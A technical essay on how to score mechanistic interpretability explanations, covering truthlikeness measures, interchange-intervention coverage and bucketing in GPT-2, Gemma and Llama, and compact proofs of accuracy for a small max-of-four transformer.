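The problem is more manageable for explanations that consist of a list of separate claims. Cevolani, Crupi and Festa (2011), in *Verisimilitude and Belief Change for Conjunctive Theories*, score such a list by counting its basic claims and ignoring whatever else follows from them, which avoids the Miller-Tichý result. If there are n basic facts to get right, the score is

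(number right)/n − φ × (number wrong)/n,

where φ is the weight on errors. At φ = 1 an error costs as much as a correct claim earns. A higher φ makes errors more expensive.

Suppose there are 12 facts about how a network performs a task. A broad account makes 10 claims about them, 8 of which are correct, while a narrow account makes 3 claims, all of them correct.

| φ | Broad account | Narrow account |
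|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 5 | −0.17 | 0.25 |

The broad account scores higher exactly when 8 − 2φ is greater than 3, or when φ is below 2.5, because it has five more correct claims and two more errors. An account with no claims about internal steps, like the trivial model of the adder, always scores 0, so the broad account scores higher than that when φ is below 4.

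Cevolani and colleagues point out that this measure is a special case of several well-known measures of truthlikeness. All of those except Niiniluoto's preferred measure rank lists like these in the same order as this one does. The choice between the broad and the narrow account therefore depends largely on φ.

### Expected truthlikeness and the weight on errors

In practice researchers don't have the 12 answers to check against. They can still estimate an account's truthlikeness by scoring it against each possible set of answers, multiplying each score by the probability that the set is correct, and adding up the results. The sum is the account's expected truthlikeness.

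An explanation can have high expected truthlikeness even when it is unlikely to be true. Suppose the broad account's ten claims are independent and each has a probability of 0.8. The probability that all ten are right is only about 0.11, but at φ = 1 the expected score is 0.5. If the narrow account's three claims each have a probability of 0.99, the probability that all three are right is 0.97, but the expected score is only about 0.25. Even an explanation with probability zero can score well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Expected Truthlikeness* notes that "seven planets", which we know is wrong, is as close to the truth as a false answer can be.

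Cevolani (2017), in *Fallibilism, verisimilitude, and the Preface Paradox*, proves that adding a basic claim with probability p to a list raises the expected score exactly when

p > φ/(φ + 1).

At φ = 2.5 the threshold is about 0.71, which explains the tie in the table. If the narrow account's three claims are among the broad account's ten, the broad account adds seven claims, of which five are right, and 5/7 is also about 0.71.

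The theorem offers one way to set the weight. A researcher who would include a claim only when at least 80% sure of it has a φ of 4 and should prefer the narrow account, while one who requires only 60% has a φ of 1.5 and should prefer the broad one. The threshold could be based on practical stakes. If relying on a false claim does four times as much harm as relying on a true one does good, φ is 4. This takes harm into account, which Levi's rule does not, but φ then varies with how people plan to use the explanation.

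The weight could also come from a general theory of accuracy, but such theories give different weights. Tichý and Oddie average distances, which amounts to setting φ at 1 because on average half of the possible answers to an omitted question are wrong. The broad account then ranks higher. The Brier score, a standard measure of the accuracy of probabilities, adds up the squared differences between the probability given to each statement and its truth value (1 if true, 0 if false). If a researcher is certain of every claim on the list and gives even odds on every omitted fact, each omission adds 0.25 to the score, each correct claim adds 0, and each error adds 1. Compared with leaving a fact out, a correct claim improves the score by 0.25 and an error worsens it by 0.75, so φ is 3 and the narrow account ranks higher.

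The Brier score also suggests a better option than choosing between the two lists, which is to give the broad account and say how confident readers should be in each part. Stating its ten claims as certain gives a total penalty of 2.5, compared with 2.25 for the narrow account. Giving each claim a probability of 0.8 instead lowers the penalty to 2.1, below the narrow account's.

The Brier score does not generally measure truthlikeness, or closeness to the truth. In its simplest form, it gives the same penalty to someone certain that there are nine planets and to someone certain that there are nine billion. Oddie argues that scores with the usual properties of the Brier score cannot consistently reward truthlikeness. Mărginean thinks such scores can be combined with truthlikeness, but only by restricting which statements are scored or giving up part of what Oddie means by closeness.

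### Accepting a list that contains errors

Cevolani developed the result about thresholds to solve the preface paradox, in which an author believes each statement in a book but admits in the preface that the book must contain some errors. On Cevolani's view, the author accepts the whole book as the best available approximation to the truth, while expecting it to be false somewhere. On Hannes Leitgeb's more cautious view, the author who publishes the book accepts only that the vast majority of its statements are true. Cevolani replies that this weaker claim gives readers too little information about the subject.

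A developer deciding whether to release a model faces a similar choice. The safer option is to accept only a statistical claim of Leitgeb's kind, that an account predicts about 90% of all swaps. Accepting the account itself as a good approximation gives the developer a description of the mechanism, but they have to remember that parts of it are wrong. Engineers can safely use Newtonian mechanics as an approximation because they know when its errors become large. Interpretability researchers often don't know this about their accounts, so a high truthlikeness score is a weak basis for certification.

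Estimates of truthlikeness can also go wrong as evidence comes in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who believes that there are either 7 planets or 100, then learns, correctly, that there are more than 7. This person concludes that there are 100, so a true discovery has led to a worse theory. In some simple formal languages, expected truthlikeness does approach actual truthlikeness in the long run if every kind of thing that exists eventually appears in the evidence. For the adder, the tests would have to include the 51 inputs that it handles by a separate procedure.

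### Miller's objection and the choice of variables

All these scores depend on what counts as one basic fact. Suppose we split one of the broad account's two errors into three claims, all wrong. There are now 14 facts, of which the broad account gets 8 right and 4 wrong. It then beats the narrow account only when φ is below 1.25.

Miller showed that rankings can reverse even if nobody adds or splits anything. Call the weather "Minnesotan" if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "Arizonan" if it is either hot and windy or cold and still. Hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan can describe any weather as completely as hot, rainy and windy can. Suppose the weather is actually hot, rainy and windy, which makes it hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan. The description "cold, rainy and windy" makes one mistake in the old vocabulary but three in the new one, where it becomes "cold, not Minnesotan and not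 Arizonan". "Cold, dry and still" makes three mistakes in the old vocabulary but only one in the new one. The new vocabulary is not logically inferior, because someone who grew up with it could define "rainy" as "hot if and only if Minnesotan".

The same thing can happen with the variables of an explanation. Suppose the adder receives the input (4, 5, 3), forms the partial sum 9, keeps the last digit, 3, and produces the total, 12. Explanation P predicts a partial sum of 8 and a last digit of 3, which give a total of 11. Explanation Q predicts a partial sum of 8 and a last digit of 4, which give a total of 12.

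| Variables on the list | P's errors | Q's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Partial sum and last digit | 1 | 2 |
| Partial sum and total | 2 | 1 |
| All three | 2 | 2 |

Either pair of variables determines the third, so the first two rows describe the same predictions. A researcher who prefers Q could make it look better by listing the total.

One reply is that some vocabularies are better because their terms pick out real divisions in nature. The philosopher David Armstrong thought that we would learn from mature science which vocabularies these are. Britton also argues, in *The problem of verisimilitude and counting partially identical properties*, that Miller's problem needs a metaphysical answer about what makes properties identical, and that Eric Barnes's earlier attempt to solve it on epistemic grounds fails. One worry is that we cannot estimate truthlikeness at all if we don't know which properties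 are the real ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that we might find evidence about which ones are, for instance by asking which properties enter into causal relations.

Interpretability researchers have an advantage here over most scientists because they can intervene on a network directly. If no location holds the partial sum in a form that the rest of the network uses, that is a reason to leave the partial sum off the list. But the adder may use the partial sum, the last digit and the total, so causal tests may not distinguish between the rows of the table. The proof by Sutter and colleagues showed that the tests also need some limit on how researchers map variables to internal values.

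Tichý went further and denied that the two vocabularies describe the same possibilities, because possibilities that differ in one respect in one vocabulary may differ in three in the other. If so, the two rankings don't contradict each other. The drawback is that, of two researchers with equivalent evidence and equivalent conclusions, one could be close to the truth and the other far from it merely because they used different terms.

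Researchers should choose an explanation's high-level variables before calculating any scores, then check whether the ranking holds with other reasonable variables. The explanation's purpose can also justify a choice of variables. If a developer wants to know whether a model recognises tests, the explanation should include a variable for this even if leaving it out would raise the score.

### Idealised models

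Scientists also use models they know from the start to be false. Richard Levins argued in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966) that ecologists cannot make a model fully general, realistic and precise at once. Some ecologists gave up generality and modelled one population in detail. Others gave up realism and wrote exact equations for idealised predators and prey. Levins preferred to give up precision, for example by saying only that one quantity rises with another. He also wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", because he trusted results shared by models with different unrealistic assumptions.

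The explanation of the adder can also be made less precise. If the network adds y and z first on the 51 exceptional inputs, then "the network always forms some partial sum" is true of all 1,000 inputs. This claim covers as many inputs as the broad account and has no errors, but it doesn't specify which partial sum the network forms on each input.

John Matthewson and Michael Weisberg, in *The Structure of Tradeoffs in Model Building* (2009), asked which of these conflicts between a model's merits are unavoidable. They separate conflicts in which improving one merit always damages another from weaker ones, such as those in which a scientist cannot improve both at once. A more precise description fits fewer possible systems, but it may fit just as many actual ones, because the systems it excludes may not exist. For instance, the claim that networks trained to add store partial sums as separate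 tens and units excludes many possible networks, but it excludes no actual ones if every network trained to add works this way.

So an account that states ten facts does not logically have to get two of them wrong. Whether a broader account is less accurate depends partly on the network. Matthewson later argued that trade-offs are more severe in biology than in some other sciences because the systems biologists study vary more. Similarly, if the adder treated all its inputs alike, a simple account could be both broad and exact. But there are 51 exceptions, so a researcher has to complicate the account, narrow it, make it vaguer or accept some errors.

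Some philosophers hold that a known falsehood can help explain a phenomenon. Catherine Elgin calls such statements "felicitous falsehoods". A standard example is a model that explains Boyle's law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume, by assuming that the molecules never collide with each other. Real molecules collide constantly. Michael Strevens argues in *Depth* (2008) that the false assumption is useful because it conveys that collisions make no difference to the law. One could object that this truth about collisions is then what explains the law, and the falsehood is only a convenient way to express it. The distinction affects scoring because "the molecules never collide" counts as an error, while "collisions make no difference to the law" counts as a correct claim.

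Explanations of networks contain similar idealisations when they treat most of the network as if it did nothing. Researchers can test whether the omitted parts make a difference by changing them and checking whether the output stays the same. But an unchanged output supports the idealisation only for the behaviour and kinds of input tested. A part that makes no difference to ordinary sums may still control what the network does on a rare input, and someone certifying a model as aligned has to worry about such inputs in particular.

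## Addition and entity retrieval: how much of the input space an explanation covers

A researcher can stop applying an explanation to the inputs where it fails its tests. The explanation then covers fewer inputs but is right about a larger share of them. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger measured this trade-off in their GPT-2 small model trained on addition. The model correctly adds all 1,000 combinations of three numbers from 1 to 10, so the only open question is how it does so.

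### What each layer of GPT-2 small holds

Pîslar and colleagues tested seven accounts of what the output of each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers holds. In three accounts, the output still holds x, y or z as a separate number. In three others, it holds x + y, y + z or x + z. In the last, the trivial model, it holds the total. For each account and layer, the researchers trained a rotation that picks out up to 256 of the layer's several thousand dimensions, then ran interchange interventions on that part.

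Up to layer 4, the accounts with separate numbers do well, so the network has not started adding. By layer 11, only the trivial model fits, so the network has finished. In between, every account except the trivial model is right only some of the time. Of the three partial sums, x + y does best, probably because GPT-2 reads from left to right and can use x, but not z, when it processes y.

We can still conclude from the trivial model's perfect score at every layer that 256 dimensions are enough to carry everything about the input that affects the answer.

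### Combined models and strength

Pîslar and colleagues concluded that a middle layer holds different quantities on different inputs. They therefore defined a combined model, which divides the inputs into groups and applies a different account to each. In their illustration, the network adds x and y first when x is at most 3, and adds y and z first when x is 4, 5 or 6. For larger x, the combined model uses the trivial model. On any input, only the variables in the account applied to that input have values.

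The strength of a combined model is the share of inputs that it does not leave to the trivial model:

strength = 1 − (inputs left to the trivial model) / (all inputs).

In the illustration, x is above 6 for 400 of the 1,000 inputs. The x + y account covers the other 600, so the strength is 0.6. Faithfulness is interchange accuracy. Using the trivial model everywhere gives perfect faithfulness but a strength of 0. The strength rises to 1 if the x + y account is used everywhere, and faithfulness then depends on how accurate that account is over the whole input space.

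To find good combinations, the researchers chose a minimum faithfulness and assigned inputs to accounts as follows:

1. For each account, take every pair of inputs and run the swap in both directions. The pair scores 1 if both swaps pass, 0.5 if one does and 0 if neither does.
2. Rank the inputs by how well they do in their pairs.
3. Go down the ranking and add each input to a region, as long as the average score of the pairs inside the region stays at or above the minimum.
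4. Give the largest region to the account that produced it, remove those inputs, and repeat with the rest.
5. When no account can meet the minimum on the remaining inputs, leave them to the trivial model.

The paper works through a small case in which each number is 1 or 2, which gives 8 inputs and 28 pairs. The minimum score is 0.4. The better of two accounts scores only 8/28, or about 0.29, over all the pairs, but 0.45 on a region of five inputs. The other account has no successful pairs among the remaining three inputs, so the trivial model covers them. The result has a strength of 5/8.

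### Results for addition and logic

For layer 7 of the addition network, Pîslar and colleagues plotted strength at minimum faithfulness levels of 1, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8. At the three higher levels, combining x + y with x alone, or with y alone, covers more inputs than any of these accounts by itself. Combining z with y + z or with x + z helps in the same way, and combining all the accounts covers the most. These combinations make sense as stages of one computation, because layer 7 has already added x and y on some inputs but still holds them separately on others. At 0.8 the combinations lose their advantage.

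The second task was to evaluate logical expressions such as "not (X and not Y)", with 64 possible inputs. At layer 10 and perfect faithfulness, no single account covers more than half of the inputs. Combining an account of X with an account of X after its own operator ("not", or an operator that does nothing) covers 75%, and the best combination reported covers 88%. At a faithfulness of 0.8, every account, single or combined, covers all inputs.

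The logic results are weaker evidence than they look, because locations with no influence on the output could produce the same combined coverage. If the location chosen for X had no influence, a swap there would never change the answer, so it would pass whenever the account predicts no change. In half of the 64 inputs, X cannot matter because the rest of the expression determines the answer ("X and false" is false whatever X is). Those 32 inputs would pass every swap among themselves, giving the account 50% coverage at perfect faithfulness. If the location for the second account, about X after its operator, also had no influence, that account would pass every swap between inputs that agree on that value, which adds 16 of the other 32 inputs. The combination would then cover 75% of inputs, the reported figure.

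Such an inert location would pass about 75% of swaps over all pairs, so a minimum of 0.8 is not a strict test. The real locations do somewhat better than that, and two inert locations could not produce the 88%. The addition results are much less vulnerable to this problem, because an inert location for x passes only swaps between inputs with the same x. The largest region it could cover perfectly therefore has 100 of the 1,000 inputs.

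Earlier work had a safeguard against this problem. In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020), Geiger, Richardson and Potts studied whether BERT, an older Google language model, follows a simple algorithm when it judges whether one sentence implies another. The sentences differ in one word, and the algorithm works out how the two words are related, then reverses the relation if the sentence contains "not". The researchers looked for sets of examples on which every swap passes, but required at least one swap in each set to change the output. A location that has no effect on the output cannot meet this requirement, which Geiger and colleagues kept in 2021.

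Strength also exaggerates what combining accounts achieves, because the procedure tests swaps only between inputs assigned to the same account. If the source and base are assigned to different accounts, the source has no value for the variable that the base's account uses, so the combined model makes no prediction. Suppose one account covers 32 of the 64 logic inputs and a second covers another 16. The first account alone passes 32 × 31 = 992 swaps, and the combination passes 992 + 16 × 15 = 1,232. Adding the second account increases coverage by half, but increases the number of predictions tested by only about a quarter.

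### Finding the inputs on which an account holds

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, use the pattern of failed swaps to find where an account goes wrong. In their interchangeability graph, each input is a point, and a line joins two inputs if the swap passes in both directions. The account passes every swap within a clique, which is a set of points that are all joined to each other.

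The graph can show whether the failures of the broad account of the adder come from a particular group of inputs or occur at random, which its 90% score does not reveal. If the failures come from 51 inputs that a separate procedure handles, the other 949 inputs form a clique. If each swap instead fails at random one time in ten, a line joins 81% of pairs, and the largest clique will have only about 40 inputs.

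Such comparisons with chance matter because a large enough graph always contains some cliques. Geiger, Richardson and Potts made this comparison for BERT and found cliques of 98, 63, 47 and 37 among their 2,678 examples. If a line joined each pair of examples with a probability of one half, the largest clique would have about 18 members, so these cliques are very unlikely to have arisen by chance. But the largest covers less than 4% of the examples.

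One stray failure is enough to break a clique, so Li and colleagues accept near-cliques, in which lines join at least 98% of the pairs. Finding the largest one is computationally hard, and they use a greedy search that starts from each of the ten best-connected inputs in turn. Their full procedure has four steps:

1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly, so that its own mistakes don't count against the account.
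2. Find a candidate location for the variable in the account.
3. Search the graph for near-cliques, which they call target buckets, and put the remaining inputs in another bucket.
4. Train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to.

The first test of this approach used GPT-2 small, trained to evaluate the formula "(A and B) or C", where A, B and C are simple facts about the input, such as whether two of its tokens are the same. The starting account was deliberately poor. It placed the final answer at a certain location at layer 7, and it passed about 78% of swaps.

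In nearly all of the target bucket, "A and B" is false, so the formula reduces to C and a location that holds only C appears to hold the answer. In most of the other bucket, "A and B" is true, so swaps inside that bucket pass only because the answer is true regardless of C. The account fails on swaps between the buckets. If A, B and C are each true half the time, a location that holds only C would pass 81% of swaps, close to the score the researchers observed. An account that is wrong about what a location holds can therefore score near 80%.

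The boundary between the buckets shows what the account is missing. Li and colleagues added "A and B" as a variable, repeated the procedure and recovered the whole structure of the formula. They could also rule out "(A or C) and (B or C)", which always gives the same answer but computes it differently. In this case, narrowing the first account helped them find a better one that covers every input.

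A researcher who stopped at the first bucket would have had an exact account with the wrong mechanism. The LessWrong post *A small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* reduces the problem to two input variables that are always equal. The system uses only the first, but an account in which it uses the second still meets the formal conditions for causal abstraction. One commenter suggests making the account conditional on the two inputs being equal. The post's author replies that this makes the predictions correct but doesn't make the explanation good. That seems right if the aim is to understand the mechanism, though someone who needs only predictions for cases where the condition holds could accept the conditional account.

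### Entity retrieval: narrowing the positional account

Language models often have to keep track of who goes with what. Given "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and the question "Who loves pie?", a model has to retrieve Ann. The prevailing explanation was positional, meaning that the model works out that pie is in the second group and then fetches the name from that group.

Li and colleagues tested this account on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, with lists of ten groups such as "John fills a cup with beer". They took 512 prompts that the model answers correctly and swapped its internal values at the last word between pairs of prompts. Only 24% of the pairs passed in both directions. But questions about the first three groups and the last one made up most of the target bucket, while questions about the fourth to ninth groups made up most of the other bucket.

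The 24% figure understates how well the account does because it counts pairs. An account that holds perfectly on four of ten equal-sized groups of questions, and nowhere else, passes on only 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of pairs. This bucket is also more informative than those in the logic task because it contains several positions, so many of the swaps inside it should change the answer.

The researchers then tested whether a classifier could recognise the region on new prompts. A classifier given only the group's position learned the rule "first three or last". Among the inputs it accepted, 90% of swaps passed, and 81% of pairs passed in both directions. Another classifier used features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal values into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Its rates were 98% for swaps and 97% for pairs. The network's internal state therefore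 seems to carry information beyond the position itself about when the positional account applies, although a classifier can also improve these figures by accepting fewer inputs.

### Entity retrieval: adding two more mechanisms

In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) had already reported the weakness in the middle of the list. They responded by making the account more complicated, proposing that models also use a lexical mechanism, which looks up the group containing the word in the question, and a reflexive mechanism, which follows a pointer straight to the answer.

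They designed swaps in which each mechanism leads to a different answer. The base input is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", with the question "What does Tim love?" The source input is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea", with the question "What does Ann love?" They copy the internal values at the last word of the source into the base.

| What the copied values contain | Answer after the swap |
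|---|---|
| The position of the group (second) | jam |
| The word in the question (Ann) | ale |
| A pointer to the answer (pie) | pie |
| Nothing that matters | tea |

The third row could also mean that the values contain the word "pie" rather than a pointer to it. To check, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used sources whose answer, such as "cod", doesn't occur in the base. The model did not answer "cod" when they made the swap at the layer they were studying, but it did when they swapped one layer later. A pointer explains this, because at the earlier layer it would point to a word missing from the base, and the model would have nothing to fetch.

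In lists of 20 groups, the positional mechanism accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle. Many of the remaining answers came from groups near the right position, so the model's sense of position seems to be blurred there. The researchers built this into a formula that gives each group i a score:

score(i) = w × N(i; p, s) + a (if i is the lexical group) + b (if i is the reflexive group).

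N is a bell curve centred on the position p, with a width s that depends on p. The weights a and b depend on where their groups are in the list. Higher scores mean higher probabilities. For 20 groups, the formula has 44 numbers to fit: one for w, three for the width, and 20 each for a and b.

The next table shows how closely several versions matched Gemma-2-2B's probabilities, where 1 is a perfect match. Each group had three members, and the columns show which member the question asked for.

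| Account | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the lexical mechanism | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive mechanism | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Every group equally likely | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The reflexive mechanism matters most when the question asks for the first member of a group. This fits how these models process text, from left to right. In "Tim loves tea", the model cannot pass information about tea back to the earlier word "Tim", so it has to answer a question about who loves tea in another way. The exact positional account does worse than spreading the probability evenly, because it puts all the probability on one group, which is often the wrong one.

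The full formula's average of 0.95 is not comparable with an interchange accuracy of 95%, because Gur-Arieh and colleagues averaged the model's probabilities over 150 swaps for each combination of positions before comparing them with the formula. An account can match an average well without predicting many individual swaps.

Both responses improve on the original account, but they suit different purposes. The formula covers the whole list and shows what the model does in the middle, but it needs 44 fitted numbers. The narrowed account covers only about four positions in ten, but it names one simple mechanism for them, and a user can check whether a new question falls within its range. Neither result is sure to hold for very different text. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues added filler sentences between the groups, the pattern stayed much the same at first, but with about 10,000 tokens of filler,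 positional information had nearly disappeared from the first half of the list, except for the first group.

### The language attribute in Llama

Li and colleagues also applied their procedure to Llama-3.1-8B's knowledge of which language people speak in a city. They trained a search for a part of the model's internal state that controls the language without affecting the country, continent, time zone or coordinates. On held-out cities, only 14.3% of swaps gave the predicted result. The interchangeability graph connected about 10% of pairs, but it contained one bucket of mostly English-speaking cities and another of mostly Spanish-speaking cities, each with an interchange accuracy of about 98%. A classifier using sparse autoencoder features assigned new cities to the right bucket 90% of the time.

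The account may still be wrong about English and Spanish. If both cities in a swap are English-speaking, the account predicts that the answer stays the same, so a location with no influence on the answer would pass. The classifier shows only that the model's internal state as a whole contains information about language, not that the part picked out by the search controls the answer.

Li and colleagues do not defend the account. They think the search separated language from the other attributes only by losing most of the information about language, so that what remains distinguishes a few large groups of cities. The bucket scores also fit a simpler possibility, that swapping this part of the state does almost nothing. Swaps between an English-speaking and a Spanish-speaking city could tell these apart by showing whether the answer ever changes as predicted. The positional account passes this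 kind of test for the ends of the list, so its narrow region is worth more than the language buckets.

### Strength ignores how much an account says

Coverage is only one part of content, so an account with little content can still have a high strength. In the first layers of the addition network, "this layer still holds x" has high faithfulness and a strength of 1, but it means only that the network has not yet used up one of its inputs. At a later layer, "this layer holds x + y" could not score higher, although it describes a step of the calculation. The exact positional account of entity retrieval and the formula with three mechanisms also have the same strength, since both apply to every question.

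A researcher who maximises strength and faithfulness together could therefore end up with a very uninformative account. An extremely detailed account would also do well on both measures. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* points out that any circuit (a part of the network that does a particular job) is technically an interpretation of itself, though not a very useful one.

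Causal scrubbing has a similar gap. It checks a hypothesis by replacing internal values that should not matter if the hypothesis is true, but *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* finds that it cannot detect whether a hypothesis is specific enough. One alternative is to measure detail directly. In *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning*, Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas propose measures that weigh how well a simple causal model agrees with a detailed one against how much information the simplification loses. Such a measure could distinguish the two claims about the addition network, which counting inputs cannot do.

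### Regions chosen after the tests

When researchers use the same swaps to choose a region and to score it, the score is biased upwards, because some of the inputs they keep passed by luck. For example, if an adder's failures were purely random, about 40 inputs would still form a clique. The account would score perfectly on those 40 even though it would be no better there than anywhere else.

Searching for locations adds to the problem, because having more candidates makes it easier to find one that does well on some group of inputs. For the addition task, Pîslar and colleagues trained 216 alignments, one for each combination of six accounts, twelve layers and three sizes. In an extreme case, Sutter and colleagues found near-perfect alignments in untrained models, although they allowed much more flexible mappings than a rotation.

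The obvious remedy is to choose the region with one set of inputs and score it with another. A bare list of inputs makes this hard because it doesn't specify which new inputs belong. The researcher needs a rule, such as "x is at most 3", or a classifier like those of Li and colleagues, who set aside 20% of their data for testing. For entity retrieval, a human-readable rule predicted where the positional mechanism applies with 90% accuracy. Reaching 98% took a classifier built on the network's internal features, which was harder to put into words.

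## Finding the largest of four numbers: explanations turned into proofs

Testing an explanation on fresh inputs removes the bias of choosing a region after the tests, but it doesn't show what happens on untested inputs. For some small networks, researchers can cover those inputs too by turning the explanation into a proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this for a network that finds the largest of four numbers. They used their explanation to prove a minimum accuracy over all possible inputs, with far less computation than running the network on every input. They call such proofs compact.

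### How the network finds the largest number

Each input is a sequence of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, so there are 64^4, or nearly 17 million, possible inputs. The network is a transformer, the type of network behind language models, with only one layer and one attention head. An attention head takes a weighted average of information from the positions in a sequence, with weights that depend on what is at each position. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these networks from different random starting points, each on less than 2.5% of the inputs. On average, the networks are right on 99.92% of all inputs.

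The network gives each of the 64 possible answers a score, and the highest score wins. By examining the weights, Gross and colleagues found a simple mechanism:

- **Attention grows with size.** Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, almost regardless of the last number in the sequence.
- **The head copies what it attends to.** Attending to 60 raises the score for 60 more than any other score. This fails only for numbers up to about 6, which are the largest of four in less than 0.02% of sequences.
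- **Little else matters.** A direct path carries the last number straight to the output, but its effect is small. The order of the numbers has almost no effect either.

On (60, 50, 20, 5), the 60 gets over 200,000 times as much attention as the 50, so the network outputs 60. Sequences with close numbers are harder. On (60, 59, 59, 59), the 60 gets only about 53% of the attention.

### From an explanation to a lower bound

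A compact proof combines a computation on the network's weights, which returns a number b, with a mathematical argument that, for any network of this design, b is never higher than the true accuracy. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the computation. Proofs range from running the network on every input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes longest, to reporting a bound of 0%, which takes no work and is true of any network.

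Gross and colleagues use the explanation to choose which computation to run. They set whatever the explanation leaves out to the values that would most hurt the network's answer, and count an input as correct only if the network would still get it right. They call this pessimal ablation. Ordinary tests replace the omitted parts with something neutral, such as zeros, so they may miss the combinations that cause errors.

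With this method, a bold explanation that turns out to be false can make the bound low but not wrong, because the argument holds for any weights. The exception is rounding error, which Gross and colleagues left to later work. The residual, whatever the explanation leaves out or gets wrong, lowers the guaranteed accuracy, so it is measured in percentage points like the claim itself. We can also see from the computation which inputs the guarantee covers, whereas we could not see where the failures were from the adder's 90% interchange accuracy.

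However, the proved claim is about the model's accuracy, not its mechanism. Running the model on every input gives the tightest possible bound without any explanation of how the model works. A tight bound is therefore evidence of understanding only if the proof is also short.

The first compact proof uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. To show that the network is right on (60, 12, 35, 7), Gross and colleagues only need to check simpler sequences with the same largest and last numbers and at most one other value, such as (60, 12, 12, 7) and (60, 35, 35, 7). Order hardly matters, so they assume the worst order instead of trying them all. The number of cases is then proportional to 64 cubed instead of 64 to the fourth power, so they call this proof cubic.

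Their sub-cubic proofs also avoid checking every combination of three numbers. If the other numbers are well below the largest, they get so little attention that one worst-case check covers many of them at once. If the second-largest number is too close to the largest, the researchers count the sequence as wrong. In some versions they simplify the table of attention values by keeping only its dominant pattern, which is that larger numbers get more attention. This pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next.

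### What shorter proofs cost

The table gives averages over the 151 networks for some of the 102 proof strategies.

| Proof | Proved accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 0.9992 | 2^47 | 2^30 |
| Cubic | 0.953 | 2^25 | 2^14 |
| Sub-cubic | 0.702 | 2^21 | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic, worst case of each part taken separately | 0.349 | 2^21 | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic, simplified attention | 0.675 | 2^22 | 2^12 |
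| Sub-cubic, simplified attention and direct path | 0.610 | 2^21 | 2^13 |
| The same, with a cruder limit on leftover errors | 0.000003 | 2^22 | 2^13 |

The cubic proof needs about four million times less compute than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. It still leaves about 790,000 sequences without a guarantee, although the average network gets only about 13,000 wrong.

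The drop from 0.702 to 0.349 shows how worst-case reasoning can lose accuracy. Suppose one part of a network lowers the right answer's score by 10 when the largest number is odd, and another part raises it by 10 in the same cases. The second part also shifts the score up or down by as much as 1, for odd and even numbers alike, depending on something else. Together the two parts never lower the score by more than 1. But a researcher who takes the worst case of each part separately may add a loss of 10 from an odd number to a loss of 1 from an even number, and has to allow for a total loss of 11. Gross and colleagues avoid much of this overestimate by moving the second part's average effect into the first before looking for the worst case.

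The method does not determine which proof is best. The basic sub-cubic proof takes about one-sixteenth as much computation as the cubic proof, but its bound is 25 points lower. For four numbers there is no practical reason to accept the lower bound, since even brute force is feasible. With longer inputs, researchers have to give up some tightness. Finding the exact accuracy of a network that picks the largest of 20 numbers would take about 2^148 operations, or 2^70 times the computation used to train OpenAI's GPT-3. The cubic proof runs in under two minutes and guarantees 88.4% accuracy on average.

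### Unexplained dimensions and compounding errors

The last column of the table, unexplained dimensionality, measures how much understanding a proof uses. It counts the values that researchers still have to read from the network after accepting the explanation's assumptions about the network's structure. Brute force treats the network as a black box and has to read 64 scores for each of 64^4 inputs, or 2^30 values. The cubic proof needs only the entries of five tables computed from the weights, about 2^14 values. An explanation with fewer unexplained dimensions is bolder, because fewer networks fit it. But these networks have only 8,320 weights, or about 2^13, so most of the sub-cubic proofs leave about as many values unexplained as there are weights.

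Across all the proofs, those that use more understanding give looser bounds. Gross and colleagues attribute this to compression, because a simpler description loses more information about a network unless the network fits it exactly. Within one type of proof, however, better understanding gives tighter bounds. When they replaced the attention table with its dominant pattern, the bounds were tighter for networks whose tables were closer to that pattern.

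Small errors can make a bound useless if nobody knows how they combine. A hundred errors of size 1 with unrelated signs typically add up to about 10, but a researcher who cannot prove that the signs are unrelated has to allow for 100. The attention table is a product of several matrices, and keeping only the dominant pattern of the whole product causes little error. When Gross and colleagues instead simplified the matrices one by one, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the bound useless. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation for why such errors don't build up.

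### Three explanations of networks that combine permutations

*Evaluating Explanations* presents compact proofs as a way to score any mechanistic explanation for accuracy and simplicity, whatever method produced it, so that researchers can compare rival explanations of the same network. One dispute concerned networks that learn to compute the result of applying two permutations, or reorderings, of five items one after the other. There are 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 possible input pairs.

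Bilal Chughtai and colleagues argued in 2023 that these networks turn each permutation into a matrix and multiply the matrices. Dashiell Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that each neuron instead checks whether the answer belongs to a class, such as the permutations that send item 2 to place 4. If not, the neuron boosts the answers outside that class. Both teams found real regularities in the weights.

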